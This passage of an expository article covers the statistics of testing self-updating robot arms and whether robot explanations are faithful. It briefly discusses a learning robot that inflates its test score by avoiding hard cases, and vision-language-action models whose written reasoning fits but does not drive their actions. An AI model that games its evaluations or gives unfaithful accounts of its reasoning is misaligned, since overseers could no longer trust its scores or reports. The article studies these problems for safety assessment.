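p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Gao and colleagues give limits of 13.9% after 20 episodes without a failure and 5.8% after 50. The arm may be much safer than that, but the test cannot show it.

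Showing that the arm fails less than once in 1,000 episodes takes 2,995 clean episodes. At two minutes each, including putting the mugs back, this is about 100 hours of testing. If the arm fails once, the total rises to about 4,740 episodes. Showing that it fails less than once in a million episodes would take three million clean episodes, or more than 11 years of continuous testing.

Now suppose the arm learns. It completes 240 episodes in an eight-hour day and updates its policy every night. Even if none of those episodes fails, engineers can only put an upper limit of about 1.2% on the failure rate of that day's version. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, they would have to stop the updates for twelve and a half working days.

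Adding up the days does not solve this. After 13 days without a failure, the arm has completed 3,120 episodes with 13 versions, which puts an upper bound of about 0.1% on their average failure rate. But if one version failed in 1.2% of episodes and the other twelve were perfect, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no failures. The record also contains no episodes with the fourteenth version, which people will work beside next.

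Engineers might try to establish trust in the update procedure instead, but then they have to count updates rather than episodes. The same procedure can produce a good policy in one run and a poor one in another. As and colleagues repeated each experiment with three random seeds. Three runs without a disaster give an upper limit of 63% on the probability of a disastrous run. To show that fewer than one nightly update in 1,000 is dangerous, engineers would need 2,995 harmless updates, which would take one arm more than eight years. A hundred arms could do it in a month if they learned independently, but someone would still have to establish that each update was harmless.

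### Independence and the practical obstacles

The 3/n rule assumes that episodes are independent and that testers draw them from the same mix of conditions the robot will meet at work. Suppose the day's 240 episodes come from 12 crates of 20 mugs, and the arm either succeeds with every mug in a crate or fails with every one. The day then provides only 12 independent results, and the upper limit rises from 1.2% to 22%. Gao and colleagues name shared set-ups, shared operators and continuous operation as causes of correlation, and they recommend analysing such results by task, run or site.

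Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied what a cautious assessor may conclude when tests might not be independent, using nuclear plants and self-driving cars as examples. They found that unless the assessor has a certain level of confidence in the system before testing begins, even favourable results will eventually reduce that confidence. In some of their scenarios, a record without failures gave less confidence than a record with a few. A plausible reason is that a few scattered failures suggest that the tests vary, while an unbroken run of successes might mean that they all repeated the same easy case.

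An arm that updates its policy after every failed grasp breaks the independence assumption, because each outcome affects the policy used in the next episode. Testers can freeze the policy during the test, but the result then applies only to the frozen version.

Testing also wears the robot's joints and finger pads, so after a hundred hours of grasping, the last episode takes place on a slightly different machine from the first. Conditions in the room may change too. Gao and colleagues cite a simulated benchmark in which changes to the camera reduced the success rate of one vision-language-action model, which relied on a single external camera, from 95.3% to 16.8%. If someone knocks the camera on a real arm halfway through a test, the episodes before and after may not be comparable.

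Resetting the scene between episodes limits how many episodes testers can run. AutoEval, by Gao and colleagues, trains one network to judge whether an episode succeeded and a separate policy to restore the scene. One test cell ran about 850 drawer-opening and drawer-closing episodes a day and needed human help three times in 24 hours. Its scores correlated closely with those from evaluations run by people (0.942 on average, where 1 is a perfect correlation). A day of 850 independent episodes without a failure would lower the upper limit on a nightly version's failure rate from 1.2% to 0.35%.

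Automatic judges are less suitable for counting rare failures. A judge that is right in 95% of cases, for successes and failures alike, is accurate enough to compare a policy that succeeds half the time with one that succeeds 80% of the time. But if 10,000 episodes contain ten failures, the judge will raise about 500 false alarms, and people will have to review them all. A judge that sees only camera images may also miss excessive force or a helper's hand outside the picture.

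Testers often cannot stage the failures that matter most. For example, they cannot put a person's hand in the arm's path 2,995 times to measure how often the arm fails to stop. They can use a dummy hand with force sensors, but they then have to show that the arm's cameras and policy respond to the dummy as they would to a real hand.

A robot that learns can also influence which situations it is tested on. Suppose one mug in ten is heavy, and the arm drops 5% of heavy mugs but only 0.1% of the others. If it lifts mugs as they come, it drops 0.59% of them. If it learns to avoid heavy mugs until they make up only 1% of its attempts, the rate falls to 0.15%, even though it is no better at lifting any of them. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a robot that chooses its own tasks may get a misleadingly high score this way. Testers can reduce the problem by choosing the mugs themselves and reporting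 results for heavy ones separately.

### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

Discarding the whole test record after each update seems wasteful if the update changed very little. Reliability engineers face a similar problem when they repair software, and some of them use Bayesian inference. They assign a probability to each possible failure rate before testing, then revise these probabilities as results come in.

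When software fails during a test and the fault is fixed, it is more cautious to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing than to start counting again from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) recounts this result, which Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997. Suppose that, before testing, every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally probable. The arm then needs 4,559 clean episodes before there is a 95% chance that the next 240 will be clean. With one failure on the record, it needs 9,237 clean episodes for the same confidence. If the failure came after 1,000 clean episodes, keeping the record leaves 8,237 to go, compared with 4,559 after a fresh start.

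Assuming that a fix changed nothing is cautious only if the fix did no harm. A programmer who corrects one line can often give reasons to believe that it didn't. But an overnight update that teaches the arm not to drop a certain mug may also make it forget a skill it relied on in earlier successful tests. A cautious tester would therefore count old failures against the new version, but would need a further argument before counting old successes in its favour.

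In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried to supply that argument for self-driving cars. They assumed that a change was an improvement, and inferred safety after the change from safe operation before it. A simplified calculation shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose engineers are 95% confident, after 3,000 episodes without a failure, that the old version fails less than once in 1,000 episodes. They are also 90% sure that the update did not raise the failure rate. If these judgements are independent, the engineers can be at least 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86%, confident that the new version also fails less than once in 1,000 episodes.

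A day of 240 episodes without a failure helps to rule out serious faults in the new version. A version that failed in 2% of episodes would have only a 0.8% chance of completing all 240 without failing. But a version that failed twice in 1,000 episodes, double the permitted rate, would pass 62% of the time. Small risks also accumulate over many updates. If each nightly update independently has a 1% chance of doing lasting harm, then after 69 nights it is more likely than not that at least one has done so.

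Confidence bootstrapping, which Bishop and colleagues developed for self-driving cars, uses a growing record to justify wider deployment in stages. The engineers limit exposure at first, then extend it as safe operation raises a conservative estimate of the chance that the next period will be free of failures. Here is a simple version of such an estimate. Let θ be the engineers' initial confidence that the policy has no dangerous fault at all, and let x be the unknown probability that a faulty policy would survive k episodes. After k clean episodes, the probability that the next k will also be clean is

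(θ + (1 − θ)x²) / (θ + (1 − θ)x)

Whatever the value of x, this is at least 83% for θ = 0.5 and at least 97% for θ = 0.9. An arm with 240 clean episodes could therefore work for another 240 with quite high confidence, far more than the 3/n rule alone would suggest.

The extra confidence comes almost entirely from θ. Engineers might justify a high θ for a small controller formally verified against every relevant hazard. It is hard to see how they could justify one for a large neural network that uses camera images to handle mugs, and they would have to justify it again after each update. Bayesian methods usefully make the premises explicit, but they can't turn a weak premise into strong evidence.

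### Comparing the old version with the new one

Engineers may instead ask only whether tonight's version works better than yesterday's, but this also takes more trials than researchers usually run. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70%, with a 5% risk of a false positive, testers need about 356 independent trials of each policy, according to Gao and colleagues. At two minutes per trial, the comparison would take three eight-hour days. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, say that robotics researchers can usually manage 10 to 60 trials.

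Testers who see a promising but inconclusive result after 20 trials may run ten more and repeat the calculation. With an ordinary statistical test, this is a form of p-hacking. Each extra look is another opportunity for a convincing lead to appear by chance, so the real error rate rises above 5%.

Sequential tests account for repeated checks of the data. Snyder and colleagues' 2025 method, STEP, applies a rule after each pair of trials to determine whether to stop or continue, up to a maximum that the testers set in advance. It keeps the false-positive rate below the chosen level and needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. If two policies perform almost equally well, the test may reach the maximum without a decision, which does not show that they are equally good.

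STEP handles only success and failure. In 2026 several of the same researchers introduced N-SCORE, which also accepts partial credit, such as the fraction of subtasks completed. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe it as a running total of evidence that starts at X = 1. After each pair of trials, the software updates it by the rule

X(new) = X(old) · (1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀))

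where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old policies, between 0 and 1, and ξ determines how strongly one result counts. For a 5% error rate, testers declare the new policy better when X reaches 1/0.05 = 20. With ξ fixed at 0.5, each win by the new policy multiplies X by 1.5 and each loss halves it. Eight straight wins are enough, but after one loss the policy needs ten wins. In practice, N-SCORE adjusts ξ from earlier results.

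If the new policy is no better, the rule works like a bet at fair or unfavourable odds, so X does not grow on average and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Testers can therefore check X after every trial.

Snyder and colleagues applied the method to existing results from five hardware tasks, with up to 50 trials per policy on each task. Running every trial would have taken 500 episodes. STEP needed 376 using only success and failure, and N-SCORE needed 286 using partial credit. Partial credit distinguished the policies at cutting an apple and cleaning up litter, which success rates alone had not done. No method distinguished them at installing a bicycle brake rotor. An older method that also accepts partial credit needed only 260 episodes, so the reduction in episodes on these tasks came from partial credit and not from N-SCORE itself.

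A 5% error rate can be misleading when a robot produces a candidate update every night. Suppose only 10 of 100 candidates are real improvements, and the test detects 80% of them. It would approve eight good candidates and, at a 5% error rate, four or five of the other 90. More than a third of the approved updates would be no better than the version they replaced. Over a year, a robot could adopt many useless or harmful changes even if its maker ran every test correctly.

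These tests compare average scores, and a higher average does not mean fewer dangerous failures. A new version might shelve more mugs and also strike the crate twice as often. Engineers would need a separate test for an increase in harm, which would again take many trials if the harm is rare. Both methods also require independent trials under the same conditions, so the two versions must stay unchanged while testers compare them.

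### Simulation as test evidence

A simulator can run thousands of episodes overnight without wearing out the robot's joints, but its results help in deciding whether to approve an update only if they predict how the hardware will behave. SIMPLER, a simulator reviewed by Gao and colleagues, reduces the visual and control differences between simulation and the real robot. Across six versions of Google robot policies and three types of task, success rates in SIMPLER had a correlation of 0.924 with success rates on hardware. A simpler check, which measured how closely each policy reproduced recorded human actions, had a correlation of only 0.308.

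A simulator whose results correlate highly with real ones ranks policies well, but its failure rates can still be wrong. For example, three policies might succeed in 90%, 80% and 70% of simulated episodes but in 45%, 40% and 35% of real ones. The correlation would be perfect, but the best policy would fail in 55% of real episodes instead of the predicted 10%. Agreement on common failures is also weak evidence of accuracy on rare ones. A simulator might model missed grasps very well and still be wrong about what happens when a mug breaks in the gripper.

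Learned world models can both underestimate and overestimate a policy's success. Gao and colleagues report that one such model, Ctrl-World, underestimated how often policies succeeded on real robots because it predicted contact and motion inaccurately. Unfamiliar actions could also appear to succeed in the predicted video even though they were physically impossible. In a larger check of this approach, researchers compared another world model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials, covering eight versions of a policy on five two-armed tasks.

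If a second network judges the predicted video, its errors add to those of the world model. SuccessVQA, a network that judges success from video, had a balanced accuracy of 99% on training videos filmed from a person's viewpoint but 62% on test videos of the same kind. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on successes and failures, so guessing would score 50%.

On-robot learning can make a good simulator unreliable even if the simulator itself hasn't changed. An updated policy may take the arm into states that the engineers never used when they compared simulation with hardware. Gao and colleagues therefore call for validating the simulator again after policy updates. It also needs to be validated again as the robot wears.

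Simulation is most valuable for finding failures that testers could not safely provoke. One method searches for disturbances that make the robot fail. Another, importance sampling, estimates how often failures would occur. It simulates dangerous conditions more often than they arise in reality, then corrects for the difference. Suppose a delivery robot meets a wet floor on one trip in 1,000 and falls on 20% of those trips. Ordinary simulation would produce about one such fall in 5,000 trips. If testers make the floor wet in half of 1,000 simulated trips, they will see about 100 falls. Wet trips are 500 times as common in this simulation as in reality, so the testers divide 100 by 500 and get 0.2 falls per 1,000 trips, or one in 5,000.

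The calculation saves a great deal of computing time, but it depends on how often floors are wet and on whether the simulated tyres slip as real ones do, neither of which simulation can establish. Engineers can use the search to decide which cases to test carefully on hardware, for example with the robot on a safety line.

### Measuring a robot over many updates

Testing one version of a robot doesn't show how the robot copes with a change or what it loses while adapting. Nguyen and colleagues propose four measures for humanoids that keep learning. These measures apply equally well to the mug-lifting arm.

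- Speed of recovery is 1/Δ, where Δ is the number of updates the robot needs to regain nearly all of its earlier performance after a change.
- Forgetting is the average drop from the best past score, over all earlier skills.
- Performance lost while adapting is the sum of the shortfalls from the earlier level until recovery.
- The rate of safety regressions is the share of update steps spent outside the permitted region.

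Suppose, with invented figures, that a robot arm shelves 100 mugs an hour before a technician fits it with longer fingers. Its owner considers it recovered once it reaches 95 an hour with the new fingers. The arm updates every night.

| Day after the change | Mugs per hour | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 |
| 1 | 75 | 25 |
| 2 | 88 | 12 |
| 3 | 96 | 4 |

The arm recovers after three updates, so its speed of recovery is 1/3. The shortfalls add up to 81, or 648 mugs left in the crates over eight-hour days. A second arm might also recover in three updates but manage only ten mugs an hour until then. The two would have the same speed of recovery and differ only in lost performance.

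Suppose the arm also has four older skills. Its scores for lifting mugs and plates have not changed, its score for bowls has fallen from 95 to 91, and its score for letting go of a trapped hand has fallen from 100 to 80. Forgetting, the average loss, is (0 + 0 + 4 + 20)/4 = 6 points. Such a small average can hide the 20-point loss, so anyone using this measure for safety should also report the worst loss. If the arm was outside its permitted region after 2 of its last 30 updates, its rate of safety regressions is 6.7%.

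The forgetting measure can also show a loss where there is none. Suppose the arm's true success rate at a skill stays at 90%, and testers try the skill 20 times after each update. Over 30 updates, there is a 98% chance that at least one test will produce a perfect score by luck. From then on, the arm will appear to have lost about ten percentage points. More trials per test would reduce this error but leave the arm less time for work.

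The safety measure depends on detecting regressions. A version that hits the crate once in 1,000 episodes will usually complete a day of 240 episodes without hitting it, and testers will count it as safe. The measure also does not account for how serious a regression is.

If a robot recovers slowly after a change, it may learn badly or the change may have been especially hard. Nguyen and colleagues call for measures that separate these causes, which requires different robots to face the same changes. No standard benchmark provides this for humanoids. Among the benchmarks, simulators and datasets they compare, only LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, targets lifelong learning. On LIBERO, continuing to train on each new task gave better transfer to later tasks than methods designed for lifelong learning but preserved old skills less well, so researchers need more than one measure.

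LIBERO does not test whether a robot can improve from its own experience while both its surroundings and its body change. Nguyen and colleagues see building a benchmark for this as mainly an engineering task, since realistic simulated scenes, automatic scoring and shared platforms for testing policies already exist. This may underestimate the difficulty of testing physical robots. Organisers can add friction to a simulated joint at the same moment for every participant, but to compare real robots fairly they would need several machines with nearly identical wear. Each trial would also wear those machines further.

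## Whether explanations of robot decisions can be trusted

Tests can show how often a robot fails, but not why it chose an action or why it behaves differently from last week. A faithful explanation, one that accurately describes what produced the action, might answer these questions. A false explanation can be worse than none, because an operator who believes it may leave a dangerous fault in place.

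### Four questions about a robot's behaviour

Suppose the mug-lifting arm reaches past a nearby mug and takes one from the back of the crate. An operator might ask why it chose that mug, or why it didn't take the nearer one. If the arm then drops the mug, the operator will want to know what went wrong. If the arm always took the nearest mug before last night's update, the operator will also want to know what changed.

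Each question needs different information. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) uses a ladder of causal reasoning whose steps are noticing patterns, predicting the effects of an action and imagining what would have happened otherwise. The arm's goal and plan may be enough to explain why it chose the far mug. To explain why it left the nearer one, someone has to work out what would have happened if it had chosen that one instead. Explaining a failure requires comparing what the software predicted with what the sensors measured. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated agent, ARTUE, that makes this comparison and then infers hidden conditions that could account for the difference.

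The question about the update compares two policies, so an explanation of a single action can't answer it. After its update, the very small network from the section on verification broke the speed limit when the hand was far from the shelf. If someone asks why the hand is moving so fast, "because it is far from the shelf" is a faithful answer for both the old and new versions, so it doesn't show that the new one breaks the limit.

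### Input attribution and counterfactuals

Input attribution divides the responsibility for an action among the policy's inputs. Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs*, discuss a neural network that docks a simulated vessel. It receives eight measurements of the vessel's position and velocity and controls three thrusters. To explain it, the researchers built a linear model tree, which sorts situations into regions and applies a simple formula in each. Suppose, with invented figures, that the formula for one region is

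thrust = 3 × distance − 4 × speed

At a distance of 2 m and a speed of 0.5 m/s, distance contributes +6 and speed contributes −2, which gives a thrust of 4.

These contributions describe the tree, and describe the network only as far as the tree imitates it well. Other attribution methods work on the network directly and highlight the parts of a camera image that supposedly mattered most. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested several of these methods on image classifiers by replacing the trained weights with random ones. Some methods produced much the same map with random weights as with trained ones. If a map barely changes when the network has lost everything it learned, engineers can't use it to find out what an overnight update did.

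A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the situation that would have changed the action. For example, the original small network commands 0.6 m/s when the hand is 0.8 m from the shelf. If an operator asks why the speed was not 0.4 m/s, a counterfactual explanation is that the network would have commanded 0.4 m/s if the hand had been 0.6 m from the shelf.

With eight inputs and several continuous outputs, the search is harder, so Gjærum and colleagues use the tree to speed it up. Their software finds the region that contains the current situation and orders the other regions by how close they are in the tree. Within each region, it looks for a situation that differs from the current one in few inputs, and only by small amounts, but produces a very different output. It then runs the original network on this situation and reports the resulting action. The search took an average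 of 0.036 seconds for the vessel and 0.21 seconds for a pendulum.

The last step makes the reported action correct for the network, even where the tree imitates the network badly. The tree may still lead the search to a poor example when a more informative one is nearby. Engineers would also have to rebuild the tree after each update, because a tree built from the old network no longer describes the new one.

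Gjærum and colleagues also found counterfactuals that no robot could encounter. Suppose the free end of a 1 m pendulum is 0.6 m to the right of the pivot and 0.8 m above it. An explanation that changes 0.6 m to 0.5 m and leaves the height alone describes a pendulum about 0.94 m long. They avoid such examples by describing the pendulum with its angle, or by adding its length as a constraint. The same problem is larger for a robot arm, because its hand can't move unless at least one of its joints does.

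### Decision trees and what VIPER proved

A decision tree chooses an action through a series of questions such as "Is the hand less than 10 cm from the shelf?" Anyone can follow the answers that led to an action. If the tree itself controls the robot, this explanation must match how the robot chose the action.

Decision trees are hard to train by trial and error, so *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduces VIPER, a method that first trains a neural network and then teaches a tree to imitate it. The current tree acts, and the network labels each situation the tree reaches with the action the network would have chosen. VIPER adds these examples to its collection, trains a new tree and repeats the process.

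VIPER trains the tree mostly on situations where a mistake could lose a lot of reward. It samples each situation in proportion to the difference between the expected reward of the network's choice and that of the worst action. If a wrong move just above the crate could lose 100 points and a wrong move in open space could lose 1, VIPER samples the first situation 100 times as often. In the video game Pong, this produced a tree that played perfectly with 769 nodes, while a standard imitation method needed 7,967.

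The researchers then proved several properties of their trees, none of which controlled a physical robot:

- In a simplified version of Pong, a 31-node tree played perfectly in tests, but a verifier found that it could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. The researchers corrected the tree, and the verifier then proved that it never loses.
- For a cart that balances a pole while moving, the verifier proved that the pole stays up for the first ten time steps, under a linear approximation of the physics.
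- For a cart that balances a pole in place, they proved that a different tree returns the system to its target from a small region around it, again under an approximation of the physics.
- For the full game of Pong, whose physics they did not have, they calculated how far the inputs could change at five randomly chosen points before the tree changed its action.

In simplified Pong, the controller was a readable tree that did well in tests, but its fault went unnoticed until the verifier found it. Once the researchers had the counterexample, they could locate the bad decision in the tree and add a node that overrode it. This would have been much harder in a neural network.

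All these proofs apply only to the trees. Bastani and colleagues note that the original network did not have the fault near the edge of the screen, but that they could not tell whether it had others. A manufacturer that runs the network and shows inspectors the tree therefore cannot claim that the proof covers the network or that the tree is a fully faithful explanation of it. If the network keeps learning, the manufacturer also has to extract and verify a new tree after each update.

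A decision tree can be too large for a person to understand as a whole. According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), people can always follow the rules behind a single action in a VIPER tree, but they cannot work through the policy themselves if the tree is deep. A tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and still earned about 4% less reward than the network it imitated. VIPER's trees also used measurements such as the position of the ball, but a tree that tested the brightness of single pixels would be no easier to understand than a network.

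### Robots that learn readable rules

Some robots learn rules in a form people can read. *Integrated Knowledge-based Reasoning and Data-driven Learning for Explainable Agency in Robotics* (Sridharan, 2023) describes a two-armed Baxter robot that plans with logical rules to rearrange objects on a table. Under one rule, the robot can't pick up an object that is below another. When someone asked why it had picked up the blue cube first, the robot answered that it had to pick up the red cube, which was below the blue one. The software used the same rules to make the plan and to answer the question, so the answer describes a real step in the planning.

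The software learns a new rule when an action's result differs from what the existing rules predict. In one example, a robot fails to lift a cup, detects that the cup is heavy and its own arm is light, and adds the rule that a light arm can't pick up a heavy object. A person can read the new rule and trace it to the failed attempt.

To test the learning, Sridharan removed five rules and ran the algorithm 20 times. Of the rules it learned, 96% were correct if harmless extra conditions did not count as errors, and 69% if they did. He then compared plans and answers with and without the learned rules, using 200 plans and 800 questions about real scenes. With the learned rules, the share of incorrect plans fell from 49% to zero. In answers to questions about why the robot took an action, the share of the designer's expected facts that were included rose from 67% to 95%.

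The designer judged those answers, and Sridharan left a study with other people for later. The readable part covers only some of the robot's decisions, because separate learned and probabilistic software recognises the objects and moves the arm. If that software misidentifies a heavy cup as a light one, the robot's explanation will repeat the mistake. The robot also gradually removes rules that it neither uses nor relearns. This clears out outdated rules but could also delete one about a rare emergency. A deletion from a list of rules is at least visible, whereas a neural network can lose the same knowledge without any readable sign.

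### Written reasons and the actions that follow

Some vision-language-action models generate a short text before each action, such as "The mug is in the gripper. Move it to the shelf." This chain of thought reads like an explanation, and a person can edit it. *Do What You Say* (2025) defines the faithfulness gap as the mismatch between this written plan and the physical result of the robot's actions.

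*Fast ECoT* (2025) tests whether a model's written reasoning affects its actions by making it act after only some of its reasoning steps, then measuring how far the action differs from the one it produces after the full text. If the action is the same after three steps as after five, the last two had no effect on it. Even with no reasoning steps at all, the difference was notably small. The paper suggests that this is because the developers started from OpenVLA, which acts without written reasoning.

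Changing a robot's reasoning text is a more direct test of whether that text affects its actions. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) gave a simulated robot arm instructions that named the wrong object, then replaced its reasoning with the text it had generated for the correct instruction. This recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate. The reasoning text therefore strongly affected what the arm did in those tasks, where only the wording determined the goal.

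Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, used the same model, DeepThinkVLA, and found that many corrections to its text had little effect on the arm. They trained a separate network to predict from the unfinished text whether the finished text would be correct, and to steer the wording if it probably wouldn't be. This raised the share of correct statements about whether the arm was holding something from 69% to 90%, but the arm's success rate hardly changed over 1,509 simulated episodes. In one case, the text wrongly stated that the gripper held a box of cream cheese, and the arm made almost the same movement after the researchers corrected it.

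The two results are compatible if the model uses its text mainly to select an object. Karnik and colleagues report that in earlier tests, DeepThinkVLA's actions were sensitive to the names of objects but not to spatial terms or the order of steps. In that case, an operator who sees the robot choose the mug named in its text might reasonably but wrongly assume that the robot also follows the statement about the grip needed to avoid dropping it.

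Karnik and colleagues got a better result with Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model. Steering raised the share of correct texts from 76% to 90% and cut the collision rate by 30% on 300 difficult simulated drives. So written reasons can usefully influence physical behaviour, but engineers have to check this for each model and each kind of statement. The warning network flagged 86% of the incorrect driving texts and 10% of the correct ones, so about a quarter of its warnings were false alarms. A separate AI model judged which texts were correct, and the researchers checked a sample of its judgements with a second judge model.

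### Correct, consistent and faithful reasons

A model's written reasoning can describe the scene correctly and still have no influence on the action. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, therefore distinguish reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that reflects how the model chose its action. They define strict faithfulness through interventions on the text. If someone changes "keep lane" to "turn right", the planned path must turn right, and the camera image must not be able to bypass the text and keep the car in its lane.

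This is difficult to test at scale, so the researchers trained a critic, Pinocchio, to check whether the parts of an explanation fit together. It checks five links, including whether the description matches the camera image and whether the planned path matches the stated reason. They then rewarded a driving model for passing these checks. On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, 61% of the model's outputs passed all five checks, compared with 43% when it was trained on path accuracy alone. Its path error was about 4% higher.

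The checks can show that an explanation is unfaithful, but they can't prove that one is faithful. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model may calculate its path without using the text and still produce text that fits. Training against a critic could make such text more convincing. The scores may be somewhat too high, because the same AI model, Gemini, provided the critic's training labels and judged the final results. In a separate comparison on 100 explanations, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link.

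The researchers also edited hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, into 66 driving images. Their best model planned a suitable path in 21 scenes and gave a suitable reason in 12, but the reason accounted for the path in only five. If paths and reasons were unrelated, both would be suitable in about four scenes by chance. The best result is described as 1.6 times that of Alpamayo, but the difference is five scenes against three. None of the models had trained on AI-generated images, and no car drove the planned paths, so the test is weak evidence about accident rates, but it does show that a good manoeuvre and a plausible reason can easily occur separately.

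### Inspecting a network's internal features

Engineers can also look for patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to ideas such as "fast" or "up". *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) reports that strengthening such patterns while the model was running changed the behaviour of simulated robots and a physical arm.

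The intervention is important because a pattern that appears whenever the arm moves fast might be a by-product of speed. If strengthening the pattern makes the arm move faster, the pattern has at least some influence on speed. But other patterns may influence speed too, so an engineer who sees no "fast" pattern can't conclude that the arm will move slowly. Learning also changes the weights that give a pattern its effect, so engineers would need to repeat the intervention after an update before relying on the old label.

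### Whether explanations help people

Even a faithful explanation may not help anyone make a better decision. Sado and colleagues cite experiments by Hase and Bansal, who showed people explanations of an AI system's behaviour and asked them to predict what it would do. The explanations that people rated as good did not necessarily help them make these predictions. Operators' satisfaction with a robot's explanations is therefore weak evidence that they understand the robot.

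Readable models can have a similar problem. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a statistical model. People who saw a simple model's internal workings were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, possibly because they had too much information to take in. The experiments did not involve robots, but an operator who has to watch a moving arm has even less attention to spare for such information.

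People may trust a robot without any explanation. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had a robot guide participants to a meeting room, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot towards an unfamiliar exit, although it had just guided half of them badly. In smaller follow-up trials, most people did not leave the way they had come in, even when the robot directed them to a dark room with no visible exit.

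These participants trusted the robot despite direct evidence that it was unreliable. A fluent explanation could plausibly make such trust harder to correct. Studies should therefore measure whether people reject a robot's bad decisions as well as whether they accept its good ones. For example, an explanation that raised acceptance of good decisions from 80% to 95% and of dangerous ones from 30% to 60% would increase trust but make the workplace less safe.

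Developers often claim that transparency builds trust without making this distinction. In *“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations*, the German science news service idw (2026) describes a robot from the Technical University of Munich that stops and waits for help when it is uncertain. Its developers then retrain it on the situations that caused it to stop. One of them says that people who work with such robots every day gain confidence in their safety, but the announcement gives no measurements of that confidence. Stopping is useful if the robot's uncertainty estimate is right. If people learn to assume that the robot is certain whenever it moves, they may be less alert when it makes a mistake without stopping.

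### Whether physical learning makes explanation necessary

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (Rudin, 2019) argues that people should make high-stakes decisions with models they can read directly. A separate explanation can't match a complicated model in every case, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user doesn't know which ones. Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models must be less accurate, and does so especially for data that consist of meaningful measurements.

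London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that careful evidence of accuracy in a particular use can matter more than an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, because experience showed that it did. Doctors have also harmed patients with treatments that had convincing explanations.

London's argument is strong for a robot with a frozen policy. If the mug-lifting arm completes enough representative episodes without a failure, its owner has good evidence that it is reliable, even if no one can explain any of its grasps. But the argument assumes that people use the same thing they tested, as they do with aspirin, whose composition hasn't changed since the earlier trials. An arm that updates every night has a different policy each morning, and one day of work provides too little evidence about that policy.

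Someone who accepts London's view could argue that engineers should validate the update procedure instead, which would be sound if they could observe enough updates. With a single arm, this would take years, as the previous section showed, and wear and new tasks would change the conditions in the meantime.

A fixed safety filter restores part of the argument, because evidence about the filter still applies when the policy changes. Its decisions are also easy to explain faithfully. Suppose a filter slows a mobile robot near a person by reducing a command from 1.4 to 1.0 m/s. The complete reason is that the robot was 1.5 m from the person and the formula's limit at that distance is 1.0 m/s. This explanation can meet both Rudin's requirement and London's for this one decision, even if nobody understands the policy that issued the 1.4 m/s command.

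A safety filter works only while its assumptions about sensing, braking and model error remain true, and only for the limits it enforces. For example, a filter that limits speed does not ensure that the arm will release a trapped hand.

A readable policy does not fill the remaining gap by itself. The 31-node Pong tree was readable but still contained a serious fault. The evidence that a fully readable policy could match a neural network is also much weaker for an arm that works from camera images than for the tables of medical or criminal records that Rudin discusses. If the readable policy made the arm drop more mugs on people, being able to read it would not make up for the injuries.

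Explanations are more valuable when a robot learns on its own hardware, because engineers have less test evidence about each version and some injuries can't be undone. Engineers therefore have good reason to keep the parts that prevent severe harm simple and readable, and to require an explanation of each change before the robot uses it. This doesn't mean that people must be able to interpret every weight or every grasp. The case for requiring that would be stronger if experiments showed that readable policies help people reject dangerous updates.

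### What an explanation of an update would need

An explanation of an update has to start with a comparison of the old and new versions in the same situations. For the small network, in which one weight rose from 1 to 1.3, engineers can calculate the difference exactly:

change in speed = 0.3 × ReLU(x − 0.2)

The update changes nothing within 0.2 m of the shelf. Beyond that, it adds more speed the further the hand is from the shelf, up to 0.24 m/s at 1 m, which is enough to break the speed limit. An engineer could use this description to reject the update or cap the speed. For a large policy, engineers would have to run the old and new versions on recorded situations and search for the largest differences, and they might miss a rare but large one.

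Comparing a robot's written reasons before and after learning is a poor way to detect changes in its behavior. Foutter and colleagues had an annotator compare a driving model's outputs in 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. The planned paths often became more accurate even when the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse. Someone who reviewed only the reasoning would have missed many of these improvements, and could miss harmful changes in the same way.

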